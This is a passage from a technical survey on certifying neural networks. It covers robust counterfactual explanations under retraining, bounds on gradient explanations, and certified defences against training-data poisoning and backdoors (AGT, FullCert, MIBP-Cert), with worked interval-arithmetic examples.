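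A proof wasn't necessary for good results in this experiment. ST-CE, a heuristic that also picks training points, reached 100% validity at a distance of 0.078, even though only 40% of its counterfactuals passed the test for a δ of 0.02.

### Training the model and its explanations together

These searches start from a trained model, but some models allow closer robust counterfactuals than others that are equally accurate. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces VeriTraCER, which trains a classifier together with a second network that generates the counterfactuals. The training loss penalizes classification errors, invalid counterfactuals and long distances between inputs and their counterfactuals. It also includes an upper bound on each counterfactual's loss under any network in a weight box.

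To tighten this bound, VeriTraCER excludes networks that change the decision on the original input. For example, a model with score x₁ − x₂ − 2, where a negative score is the desired outcome, gives the input (4, 1) a score of 1 and the counterfactual (−4, −1) a score of −5. If both weights and the bias can change by up to 2, the counterfactual's score can be anywhere from −17 to 7, so the ordinary test fails. But the network that produces 7 gives the original input a score of −7, which reverses the original decision, so VeriTraCER excludes that network.

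Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the bias b. Keeping the original decision requires 4w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0. The counterfactual's score is

−4w₁ − w₂ + b = 2b − (4w₁ + w₂ + b) ≤ 2b,

and b is at most 0, so the score can't be positive. For deeper networks, a method called Simul-CROWN computes linear bounds for both inputs and solves the same kind of problem.

Leaving out these networks makes sense for an applicant who hasn't acted yet, since the new model would already approve the old application. But an applicant who has followed the advice has different data, and one of the omitted networks could approve the old application and reject the new one, as in the example.

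Meyer and colleagues certified 70%, 81% and 97% of VeriTraCER's counterfactuals on three datasets (HELOC, credit card defaults and online courses, respectively). For the same weight changes, they certified 26%, 0% and 0% of the counterfactuals from CounterNet, the joint training method that VeriTraCER builds on.

The difference was much smaller in tests with retrained models. With new random starting weights, VeriTraCER's counterfactuals stayed valid in 93%, 88% and 94% of cases, and CounterNet's in 92%, 82% and 92%. Joint training seems to account for most of the measured robustness, with verified training mainly adding the certificates. VeriTraCER's counterfactuals also required large changes to the input. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, their average distance from the original input was 0.250, compared with 0.038 for a method that searches for counterfactuals where the model's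 output changes slowly.

### Sampling the box

A worst-case test rejects a counterfactual even if only a tiny fraction of the networks in the box would invalidate it. Marzari and colleagues consider this too strict and propose APΔS, which draws n networks at random from the box and accepts the counterfactual if it is valid for all of them. A counterfactual that is valid for less than a share R of the box passes with probability below Rⁿ, which is 0.1% for R = 0.995 and n = 1,378. A counterfactual that passes is therefore valid for at least 99.5% of the box, with 99.9% confidence.

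APΔS needs only ordinary evaluations and works for any architecture. It finds the largest box that passes by doubling the radius until a draw fails, then narrowing down the limit by repeated halving. Across four datasets, using APΔS instead of the exact test reduced the average distance of the counterfactuals by 10% to 64%.

The saving comes partly from random weight changes cancelling each other out. If a score is the weighted sum of 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight can change by up to 0.1, the score can fall by 10 in the worst case, but the largest fall in 1,378 random draws is typically about 1.9. A score of 3 would easily pass the sampling test but fail the exact one. However, retraining moves the weights together to fit new data rather than drawing them at random from the box, so a small share of bad networks in the box doesn't imply a small chance that retraining will produce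 one.

The confidence level also applies to a single test, but a search runs many tests and may keep a counterfactual that passed by luck. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, retested APΔS's counterfactuals with fresh draws. On a dataset of wine ratings, about a fifth failed.

### Explanations based on gradients

Another common type of explanation uses the gradient, the rate at which the output or the loss changes with each input feature. Someone can manipulate such explanations by altering a model's weights to hide its reliance on a feature such as race while barely changing its predictions. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far the gradient can change when the weights, the inputs or both vary within intervals.

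Their method first runs IBP forwards to find the range of every neuron. It then applies interval arithmetic to backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights and the slopes of its activation functions. A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input interval is positive, 0 if it is negative, and anywhere in [0, 1] if it contains zero. The method multiplies uncertain matrices using the midpoint-radius rule, and the whole calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

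In the six-weight network from the first worked example, both hidden neurons stay active when every weight can change by up to 0.1. The output's gradient with respect to the first input is the sum over the two paths, 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and its interval is [1.62, 2.42]. The gradient with respect to the second input is −0.5, and its interval is [−0.85, −0.15]. So in every network in the box, raising the first input raises the output and raising the second lowers it.

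The result is a box of possible explanations. The method can rule out an attack that aims for a particular false explanation by finding the point in the box closest to that target and checking that the two are still too different. It can also rule out any large distortion by checking that the point farthest from the original explanation is still close enough to it. These tests are sound but incomplete.

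Training can also penalise the width of the box. Of the methods compared, only this one produced networks with certified explanations on all six datasets, which ranged from financial records to colour medical images. Some of the robustness comes from learning a simpler function, because stronger penalties make the network closer to linear. In an example with two input features, the strongest penalty produced an entirely linear classifier.

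### Retraining can move weights a long way

All these certificates assume that the new weights lie in a small box around the old ones. Hamman and colleagues object that weights can change greatly while predictions hardly change. Swapping the two hidden neurons in the six-weight network, together with their connections, leaves every output the same but changes some weights by 2. A box wide enough to contain both versions would also contain networks that behave completely differently. Nothing keeps the neurons in the same order when training starts from new random weights, so large changes of this kind are normal.

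Hamman and colleagues therefore describe retraining by its effect on predictions. They call a random model change naturally occurring if it satisfies three conditions:

- The new model's average output for each input, over the randomness of retraining, equals the old model's output.
- The outputs vary little between retrainings for inputs that resemble the data.
- A constant γ limits how fast any of the models' outputs can change with the input.

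Their test samples k points x_i from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ around the counterfactual x. If m is the old model's probability of approval, the counterfactual's stability is

R = (1/k) Σ ( m(x_i) − γ‖x − x_i‖ ).

This is high if the old model confidently approves the whole neighbourhood. The new model's probability of approval is then at least R − ε, with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −kε² / (8(γ + γ_m)²σ²) ),

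where γ_m is the old model's own rate limit.

This guarantee also depends on a strong assumption, that every new model's average prediction around the counterfactual is within ε/2 of the old model's. This is close to assuming that retraining doesn't matter there. In practice γ is unknown, so the algorithms replace γ‖x − x_i‖ with |m(x) − m(x_i)|, which the proof doesn't cover. The algorithms still work well. On HELOC, counterfactuals that passed the test stayed valid for 98% of new random starts, compared with 39% without the test, but they were two and a half times as far from the original input.

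Each description of model changes covers some changes that the other excludes. Marzari and colleagues show that networks drawn from a weight box can have a different average output from the original network, which violates the first condition. Hamman and colleagues also prove that someone can always design a similar model that invalidates one chosen counterfactual, so no test of this kind can protect against deliberate changes. A weight-box certificate protects against deliberate changes that keep the weights in the box.

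### Calibrating the box

Jiang and colleagues accept that nobody can bound how far the weights move when a model is trained from scratch, and they suggest choosing δ from observed retrainings. If the owner only fine-tunes the model on new data, δ can be the weight change measured in trial runs. For HELOC, fine-tuning on 10% of the new data gave a δ of 0.04.

For training from scratch, they retrain several models and increase δ until every counterfactual in a validation set remains valid for every retrained model. On HELOC, this gave a δ of only 0.02. Retraining from scratch appears to need a smaller box than light fine-tuning, even though it can move the weights much further. The calibrated δ is a safety margin that was large enough for the counterfactuals and models tested, and it does not describe where the new weights are.

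Several experiments suggest that such a margin works. Marzari and colleagues retrained one network for each of four datasets. On a credit dataset, some weights moved by 1.28, more than 25 times the certified change of 0.05, but all 50 counterfactuals from the exact test remained valid. The same happened on the other three datasets, where the largest weight changes were two to four times the certified amount.

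Kostrzewa and Zięba ran a broader test, changing each model in eight ways, including new random starts, resampled data, flipped labels and different architectures, with 25 new models for each. The table shows the average share of these models for which a counterfactual stayed valid. The distances are on a different scale from those in the earlier table.

| Method | Basis for robustness | Valid, breast cancer | Distance | Valid, HELOC | Distance |
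|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | none | 68% | 1.16 | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training point | none | 95% | 1.55 | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | random draws from a weight box | 59% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | proof over a weight box | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | sample of 32 retrained models | 97.0% | 1.86 | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX | predictions near the counterfactual | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |

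RNCE used a δ of just 0.005. On HELOC, it raised validity by 16 points over the nearest training point, with counterfactuals about a tenth farther away. But Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this gain to their retraining procedures and point out that another procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate. RobX, which doesn't consider weights, did slightly better.

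On the breast cancer data, APΔS counterfactuals stayed valid under 94% of small random weight changes but only 11% of retrainings from new random starts. Small weight changes altered 1% of the models' predictions on average, while retraining from a new start or on resampled data altered nearly 5%.

Setting δ to the weight changes that actually occur doesn't solve the problem. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured these changes between models trained from different random starts and got radii of 0.62 to 0.71 for a breast cancer dataset and 0.89 to 0.96 for a diabetes dataset. With boxes this wide, APΔS found no counterfactual for any case they tried.

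Trial retrainings alone give only a modest guarantee. If a counterfactual survives 15 independent retrainings of the same kind, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that it would survive at least 82% of such retrainings. BetaRCE computes a bound of this type directly. More recent methods also replace the weight box with a collection of models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a generator on the average predictions of an ensemble, and the user sets the minimum average probability that a counterfactual must reach. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses a Bayesian model and requires its predictions to have high confidence and low variance.

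A lender who wants a guarantee can instead restrict the updates. If training projects the weights back into the certified box, as in the previous section, every counterfactual certified for that box stays valid. The lender then can't retrain from a new random initialization or change the architecture. The lender could also compute a box that contains every model retraining could produce from a stated set of data changes, and check the counterfactuals against that box.

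## Abstract Gradient Training: bounding every model that poisoned data could produce

A model's owner rarely knows everyone who contributed to the training data, and modern datasets are too large to check by hand. Attackers can exploit this by poisoning the data. Sosnin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that altered just 1% of the training data to make models produce errors the attacker had chosen, and one that could make a lane-detection system misread road markings whenever a traffic cone was in view. Defences usually target known attacks, so attackers design new ones to get round them.

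Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) gives a guarantee against every attack of a stated size. It runs alongside ordinary training and keeps a weight box that contains the weights training would produce on any dataset the attacker could have supplied. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights, and each training step moves and widens it. After training, the owner can certify predictions over this box in the same way as for any other weight box.

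### What the attacker may change

The certificate depends on a perturbation model, which Sosnin and colleagues write as the set T(D) of all datasets that could result from changing the original dataset D. They consider three kinds of change:

- Removal takes out up to n training points.
- A bounded change alters up to n points, moving each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. In classification, the attacker can switch the label to any other class.
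- Substitution replaces up to n points with arbitrary new ones.

The attacker may know the model, its initial weights, the training data and their order, and can adapt the attack during training. The reachable parameters are all the weights that training could produce from any dataset in T(D).

The owner may only have data that someone has already poisoned. Reversing a bounded change or a substitution takes a change of the same size, so if D is the poisoned dataset, T(D) contains the clean one. The box built from the poisoned data therefore contains the model that clean data would have produced. If every network in the box gives an input the same label, the poisoning hasn't changed that prediction. This argument fails for removal, because removing more points can't restore the missing ones.

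### Replacing datasets with weights

Let M(D) be the weights that training produces from D, and let J(θ) measure the damage to a model with weights θ, such as its error rate on a test set. The owner wants to know the largest value of J(M(D̃)) over all datasets D̃ in T(D). Trying every dataset is infeasible, because even an attacker who can only delete 100 points out of 10,000 has more than 10²⁴¹ possible datasets to choose from.

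The central theorem replaces this search with one over weights. If a set Θ contains all the reachable parameters, then

max { J(M(D̃)) : D̃ in T(D) } ≤ max { J(θ) : θ in Θ }.

The inequality holds because the model trained on the most damaging dataset lies in Θ, so the maximum over Θ is at least as large as that model's value. When Θ is a weight box, IBP can bound this maximum.

The theorem holds for any valid Θ, but AGT's way of computing one assumes that the order in which training uses the data, the initial weights and the hyperparameters (such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps) stay the same whatever the attacker does. The guarantee therefore covers one planned training run with one random seed. Training with another seed may give weights outside the box, even on clean data. Fixing the hyperparameters also means that they can't depend on the data. For example, if poisoned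 data would lead the owner to train for longer, the resulting model may lie outside the box.

Sosnin and colleagues note that AGT could relax these assumptions, but this would take more computation and loosen the bounds. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead models training as a random process and gives guarantees that hold with a stated confidence.

### One training step

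Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss for each training point in a batch. It then averages these gradients, multiplies the average by the learning rate α and subtracts the result from the weights. AGT does the same calculation with intervals.

The bounding begins with the forward pass, which computes an interval containing each neuron's possible values for any weights in the current box. If the attacker can change features, the input is an interval too. In the experiments, each quantity is bounded with both IBP and the version of CROWN for uncertain weights, and the tighter bound is kept. CROWN tends to be tighter for deep networks, while IBP can be tighter for small ones.

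The next stage bounds the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. For the squared error (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the output and y is the label, this derivative is 2(ŷ − y). In the six-weight network from the first worked example, with every weight uncertain by 0.1, the output lies in [0.10, 1.90]. If the label is 2, the derivative lies in [−3.8, −0.2]. If the attacker can also change the label by up to 0.1, it lies in [−4, 0].

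AGT then carries this interval backwards through the network. Wicker, Heo and colleagues used interval backpropagation to bound gradients with respect to the inputs, and AGT extends it to the weights. A weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the derivative at the neuron it feeds into. With the label fixed at 2, the derivative at the output lies in [−3.8, −0.2]. The first output weight's input is a hidden value in [1.7, 2.3], so the weight's gradient lies in [−8.74, −0.34]. To bound the derivative at the first hidden neuron, AGT multiplies [−3.8, −0.2] by the output weight, which lies in [0.9, 1.1], and by the ReLU's slope, which is 1 here. The result, [−4.18, −0.18], also bounds the gradient of that neuron's first weight, because that weight's input is 1.

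With exact weights, these two gradients are −4 and −2, so the intervals are wide. But both intervals contain only negative values, so this training point pushes both weights up in every network in the box.

After combining the gradients from the whole batch, AGT updates each weight's interval:

- new lower end = old lower end − α × upper bound on the average gradient
- new upper end = old upper end − α × lower bound on the average gradient

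In three measurements from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, a training step took about 1.3 to 9.6 times as long with AGT, although Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT typically less than doubles the running time of ordinary training. A step took 53 seconds with AGT instead of 42 for the steering model described below, 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 for the electricity model, and 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for the retinal scans.

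### Combining the gradients in a batch

AGT uses the limit of n changed points when it averages the gradients, because allowing for changes to every point in the batch would make the box needlessly wide. The averaging rule depends on the perturbation model, and AGT applies it to each weight separately. Suppose the batch has b points, and the gradient from an unchanged point i lies between L_i and U_i for every network in the current box.

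Under removal, the average gradient is highest when the n lowest gradients are missing. Its upper bound is therefore the average of the b − n largest values of U_i, and its lower bound is the average of the b − n smallest values of L_i. (The paper describes this as sorting by magnitude, but its proof sorts by signed value. Sorting by absolute size can give false bounds when gradients are negative.)

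Substitution needs a change to training itself. An arbitrary new point can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite interval would contain every possible average. The owner must therefore clip the gradient from each point, replacing any entry above κ with κ and any entry below −κ with −κ. A new point can then add at most κ to the sum, and the average lies between

( sum of the b − n smallest L_i − nκ ) / b and ( sum of the b − n largest U_i + nκ ) / b,

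where L_i and U_i now bound the clipped gradients. The guarantee holds only if the deployed model also came from clipped training. Differentially private training uses clipping too, but usually shrinks a point's whole gradient to a maximum length. Clipping each entry separately suits intervals better.

For bounded changes, AGT computes a second interval for each point, from L̃_i to Ũ_i, which also covers the allowed changes to its features and label. Altering point i can raise the upper bound on its gradient by Ũ_i − U_i. To get the upper bound on the average gradient, AGT adds the n largest of these increases to the sum of all the U_i, then divides the total by b. It computes the lower bound in the same way, using the n largest decreases.

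A one-weight model shows how these rules differ. The model predicts wx, every training point has x = 1, and the four labels are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The loss is squared error, the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch contains all four points. The gradients are −4, −2, −1 and −1. They average −2, so ordinary training moves the weight to 0.2. The table shows what happens if the attacker can alter one point.

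| Allowed change to one point | Average gradient | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.2 |
| Label moved by up to 0.1 | [−2.05, −1.95] | [0.195, 0.205] |
| Removal | [−2.33, −1.33] | [0.133, 0.233] |
| Substitution, clipping at 4 | [−2.75, 0] | [0, 0.275] |
| Substitution, clipping at 1 | [−1, −0.5] | [0.05, 0.10] |

Without clipping, an attacker who replaces one label with a million would move the weight to about 50,000 in one step. Clipping at 4 prevents this without altering any of the original gradients. Clipping at 1 tightens the guarantee by making the final interval more than five times narrower, but it also shrinks every original gradient to −1, so the model learns less and the weight moves only to 0.1 on clean data.

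These intervals are exact because the model has only one weight. With more weights, the rules can assume different worst points for each weight. Suppose three points have gradients (−3, 0), (0, −3) and (0, 0) for two weights. Removing the first point makes the average gradient 0 for the first weight, and removing the second makes it 0 for the second weight. The bound for one removal allows both averages to be 0 at once, but no single removal can make both 0.

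### The second step

After one step with one removable point, the weight in the example lies in [0.133, 0.233]. The gradient for a label y is 2(w − y), so AGT now has to bound it over this interval. The gradient lies in [−3.73, −3.53] for the label 2, in [−1.73, −1.53] for the label 1, and in [−0.73, −0.53] for each label of 0.5.

The three smallest lower ends average −2.07, and the three largest upper ends average −0.87. The new interval therefore runs from 0.133 + 0.087 = 0.22 to 0.233 + 0.207 = 0.44.

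After two steps, the true range of the weight is 0.18 wide, while AGT's interval is 0.22 wide. If the point with label 2 is missing from the start, the weight is 0.133 after one step and 0.24 after two. If a point with label 0.5 is missing instead, the weight is 0.233 and then 0.42. With all four points, it is 0.36 after two steps.

The excess arises because the update uses the old weight twice, once as the starting value and once inside the gradient. The lower end, 0.22, combines a starting weight of 0.133 with a gradient that only occurs at a weight of 0.233. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this excess by describing all of training in one exact optimization problem, but so far only for small linear models.

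### Limits per batch and per dataset

AGT's calculation lets the attacker choose n points to change in each batch independently, so a point that appears in two batches can be poisoned in one and clean in the other. This makes the bounds looser, but it means AGT can process each batch without tracking which points it has already treated as poisoned.

Across the whole dataset, the certificate covers only n changed points, because all of them might fall in the same batch. The electricity dataset below has about two million records, so one pass with batches of 10,000 takes about 200 steps. If n is 100, the certificate covers 20,000 changed records as long as no batch contains more than 100 of them, but only 100 records, or 0.005% of the data, if the attacker can concentrate the changes in one batch.

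An attacker who doesn't control the order of the data can't concentrate the poisoned records in one batch, and Sosnin and colleagues suggest a probabilistic guarantee for this case. If someone changed 13,000 of the two million records and the owner then shuffled the dataset at random, the chance that any batch would contain more than 100 changed records would be below 1%. When a batch contains the whole dataset, as in the four-point example, the limit per batch is the same as the limit for the dataset.

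### Certificates for three kinds of attack

After training, the same box can give certificates against attackers with different aims. An untargeted attacker tries to make the model useless, so J is the average loss over a dataset. For squared error, the worst loss on one input is the squared distance from the true label to the farther end of the output interval. Averaging these worst losses gives an upper bound on J.

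In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to push particular predictions outside a set of acceptable answers. If this set contains only the true label, the bound gives the certified accuracy, but the set can also include harmless mistakes. For example, it may be acceptable for a driving system to mistake a lane marking for a person, but not the reverse. AGT rules out a class if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another class's score. The prediction is safe if all the remaining classes are acceptable.

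A backdoor attack poisons the training data so that the trained model makes a mistake when the input contains a trigger but behaves normally on other inputs. To certify against it, the owner bounds the output over the weight box and over every input the attacker could present. In the experiments, the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε. A small ε covers a faint pattern spread over the image but not a white square in one corner, which changes a few pixels by much more than ε.

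The perturbation model also affects how much the owner can certify. Sosnin and colleagues compared the rules on a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Removal gave the tightest bounds because it involves only gradients from points already in the batch, while substitution gave the loosest because it also covers all the other changes. Predictions far from the class boundary could be certified against the largest attacks.

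On similar data, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* reports that flipping five labels loosened the bounds about as much as making small feature changes to 50 points. A flip changes a label from 0 to 1 or back, which is much larger than the feature changes. In regression, where label and feature changes can be equally small, changing the features has a larger effect. This is because the features affect both the forward and the backward pass, while the label enters only at the start of the backward pass.

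### Household electricity

The three main case studies cover a small network trained from scratch and two larger ones that Sosnin and colleagues trained further on new data. The table shows the settings, and its last column gives the number of points the attacker could change in each batch.

| Task | Layers trained under AGT | Batch size | Passes through the data | Poisoned points per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
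| Household electricity use | all | 10,000 | 1 | up to 10,000 |
| Retinal scans | final dense layer | 6,000 | 2 | up to 600 |
| Steering angles | dense layers | 10,000 | 2 | 300 in the illustrated example |

The first task was to predict household electricity use from 11 features. The main network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and AGT bounded its mean squared error on test data throughout training. The bounds loosened when the attacker could change more points or make larger changes, but they remained informative even with n = 10,000, where the attacker could slightly change every record in the dataset.

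Other tests fixed the attack at 100 points per batch, with feature changes of up to 0.01, and varied the training setup. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster but also loosened its bounds faster. Larger batches gave tighter bounds. The attacker could change every point in the smallest batches, which contained 100 points, but only 1% of a batch of 10,000.

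*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* also simulates attacks on the same network. One attack picked 2,000 random points from each batch and changed their features by up to 0.02, in the direction that best pushed chosen weights towards a target. The weights stayed close to their values in clean training, while AGT's box was much larger. Another attack added copies of one example's input with random labels, to stop the network from learning that example. The loss on the example stayed well within the certified bounds.

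These attacks confirm that the box is wide compared with what a simple attacker can achieve. They don't show how much of that width is slack, because they used randomly chosen points and a better attack might have moved the weights further.

### Retinal scans

The second task was to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The dataset contains three types of abnormality, the rarest of which is drusen, small deposits under the retina. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons on everything except the drusen images. They then added the drusen images as possibly poisoned data and trained only the final dense layer. The certificate assumes that the first stage used clean data.

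The first stage used a robust training method so that small changes to a scan would have little effect on the features that reach the dense layer. In the second stage, half of each batch, or 3,000 images, showed drusen. Without poisoning, this stage raised accuracy on drusen from about 50% to over 80%.

Certified accuracy fell as the attack grew. If certified accuracy is lower than the network's accuracy before it was trained on the drusen images, the certificate can't rule out that the new data made the model worse.

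When the attacker could only change labels, certified accuracy reached this point at about 600 mislabelled images per batch, or 20% of the drusen images in it. (An appendix to the 2024 paper gives the share of new images as 30% instead of 50%, which would make 600 a third of the drusen images in the batch.) Across the whole dataset, the strict guarantee covers 600 of the 7,754 drusen images, or about 8%. When the attacker could only change pixels, the limit was about 500 images with changes of 0.02 per pixel.

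Allowing changes to both pixels and labels made the bounds fall faster. Adjusting the clipping level could raise certified accuracy while lowering accuracy on clean data. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the gain in certified accuracy to a larger κ. But under their own rule, a larger κ gives each new point more influence and alters the clean gradients less, so they probably mean stronger clipping.

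In a simulated attack, randomly mislabelling drusen images as healthy reduced accuracy considerably, though accuracy stayed within the certified bounds. The low certificates therefore reflect a real vulnerability, not only loose interval arithmetic.

The certificates against backdoors were much weaker. With pixel changes of only 0.009 at test time, certified accuracy fell below 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, even with no poisoned training data. Most of this weakness comes from checking changed inputs, and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* suggests using a tighter verifier for that step. It could use the same weight box, so the owner wouldn't have to repeat the training.

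### Steering angles

The third task used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. It has convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then trained only the dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting. The attacker could change the recorded steering angles but not the images.

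Training on the sixth video reduced the error on it, as it would without AGT. The certified error rose with the number of poisoned labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how far the attacker could move each label. In the illustrated example, the attacker could change 300 labels per batch by up to 0.01, and AGT gave a range for the steering angle on each image. A range is more useful here than a certified class because an engineer can compare it with the steering error the car can tolerate.

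The images were clean and the convolutional layers were fixed, so the input to the dense layers was known exactly. All the uncertainty came from the labels and the dense layers' weights. The same applies to the retinal network when only labels can change. These two studies show that AGT can protect the last stage of training in a larger network, but they do not show whether it could give useful bounds while training the convolutional layers.

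### Large batches and short training runs

The attacker's n points influence the average gradient less in a larger batch. In the four-point example, moving one label by 0.1 changes the average gradient by 0.05, while in a batch of 400 points the same move would change it by 0.0005.

Short training helps because the box can never shrink. Each update adds α times the width of the gradient interval to the width of each weight's interval, and this amount is never negative. Even a batch with no poisoned points widens the box, because the uncertainty from earlier steps makes its gradients uncertain. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful guarantee.

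The electricity network received only about 200 updates. A classifier for MNIST digits was trained for three passes with all 60,000 training images in a single batch, so AGT had to follow only three updates. Training an image classifier usually takes thousands. Anyone who wants a certificate may therefore have to accept a less well-trained model, or start from one trained on trusted data, as in the retinal and steering studies.

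### More than two classes

AGT's guarantees are also weaker for classifiers with many classes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which uses the probabilities that the softmax computes from the scores. The loss's derivative with respect to a class's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of that class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

AGT bounds each probability p with the sound softmax calculation described earlier for CreINNs. Suppose ten classes all have scores between −0.5 and 0.5. Each probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.23. The box formed by these intervals ignores the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, so it allows all ten to be 0.23 at once, for a total of 2.3.

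Flipped labels add to the problem. The attacker could have chosen any new label, so AGT lets y range from 0 to 1 for all ten classes, even though an actual flip, such as 3 to 7, changes y for only two. This widens all ten gradient intervals by 1. Because each class has its own weights in the last layer, a single possible flip loosens the bounds on all of those weights. With two classes and a single output, only one interval widens.

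The owner can recover some of this if the attacker can confuse only certain classes, such as 3 and 7. AGT then uses the wide range of y only for those two classes, and the other eight keep their exact labels.

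## FullCert and MIBP-Cert: why weight intervals grow during training and what exact solvers change

AGT's weight box can only widen during training, so its guarantees work best for short training runs. FullCert, a similar method from another group, has the same problem, and the FullCert paper identifies when the bounds start to diverge. Both groups have since replaced some of the interval arithmetic with exact optimization.

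### FullCert

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) considers an attacker who can move each feature of every training point by at most ε and also change the test input. Like AGT, FullCert carries intervals through the forward and backward passes of each training step. It then certifies predictions over the final weight box and the allowed test inputs together.

With changes of up to 0.001 per feature, FullCert certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons, a version of the crescent data used to test AGT. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, it certified 60% with pixel changes of up to 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy was higher when training started from a network partly trained on 100 clean examples.

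In another test on Two-Moons, Lorenz and colleagues trained two-layer networks from ten random starts. Average certified accuracy was 84% at ε = 0.0001, 72% at ε = 0.01 and 37% at ε = 0.1. At the larger ε values, some runs failed to converge.

### Why the intervals diverge

Suppose a model predicts wx and has one training point, with x = 1 and a label y that could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25. The loss is squared error, w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is 2(w − y), so a training step replaces w with

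w − 0.2(w − y) = 0.8w + 0.2y.

The uncertain label adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the width of w's range in every step. The right-hand side shows that the step also multiplies the existing width by 0.8. But interval training evaluates the left-hand side and treats the two occurrences of w as independent. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the existing width is multiplied by 1.2 instead.

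| Steps | True range of w | Width | Range from interval arithmetic | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.15, 0.25] | 0.10 | [0.15, 0.25] | 0.10 |
| 2 | [0.27, 0.45] | 0.18 | [0.25, 0.47] | 0.22 |
| 5 | [0.50, 0.84] | 0.34 | [0.30, 1.04] | 0.74 |
| 10 | [0.67, 1.12] | 0.45 | [−0.41, 2.19] | 2.60 |
| 20 | [0.74, 1.24] | 0.49 | [−8.35, 10.32] | 18.67 |

The true width never exceeds 0.5, while the interval's width grows without limit. After ten steps, every model that training could produce gives a positive output for x = 1, but the interval can't certify this.

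Lorenz and colleagues show that divergence begins when the weight interval first overlaps the range of possible optima. In the example, the best weight equals the label, so the optima range from 0.75 to 1.25. For the first four steps, every possible gradient is negative, so both ends of the interval move up. After the fourth step, the interval is [0.32, 0.86], which overlaps the range of optima. The gradient can now have either sign, so in the fifth step the lower end moves down while the upper end keeps rising. Their analysis assumes a convex loss with a single optimum, so it explains the divergence but doesn't predict when it will happen in a real network.

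They conclude that certified training should use few steps and a small learning rate, so that the interval doesn't reach the optimum too early. The advice about the learning rate is doubtful if training has to make the same progress. In the one-weight model, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give an interval 3.12 wide, compared with 2.60 for ten steps at 0.1. Larger steps also did better in FullCert's experiments. On Two-Moons with an ε of 0.01, certified accuracy was 71% at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, and 75% at 1. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this was because the faster training needed fewer steps.

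Batch size made little difference, with 72.5% certified for batches of 50 and 70.5% for batches of 1,000. Larger batches tighten AGT's bounds because the points an attacker can change make up a smaller share of each batch. This doesn't happen in FullCert, where the attacker can change every point.

The problem is easy to fix in the one-weight model by evaluating 0.8w + 0.2y, where each unknown appears once. In a neural network, each weight's gradient depends on many other weights through products and ReLUs, and generally no such rearrangement exists.

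### Encoding one training step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) therefore gives the whole training step to an optimization solver. The solver treats the data, old weights, neuron values, gradients and new weights as unknowns and relates them with equations. Products of unknowns remain exact, and yes-or-no variables record which ReLUs are active. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ty), where t is the label (1 or −1) and y is the output. Its slope takes only two values, so the solver can represent it exactly too.

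The solver then finds the smallest and largest possible new value of each weight and bias. For a network with m weights and biases, this requires solving 2m optimization problems per step. The method keeps only the resulting intervals and uses them as the starting box for the next step.

A small network from the paper shows how this tightens the bounds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [0, 2]. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic gives the hidden neurons the ranges [0, 4] and [0, 2], and the output the range [−4, 2]. But an output of 2 is impossible, because the first neuron is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 2 only when x₁ is 2. The solver uses the same inputs for both neurons and finds the true range, [−4, 0].

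The tighter range also helps in the backward pass. For a label of 1, the slope of the hinge loss is −1 when the output is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. The exact range fixes the slope at −1, while the interval range allows both values.

In the one-weight model, solving each step exactly gives the true range throughout, and the interval even shrinks whenever it is wider than 0.5. Lorenz and colleagues argue that MIBP-Cert therefore avoids FullCert's divergence, and they saw no divergence in their experiments.

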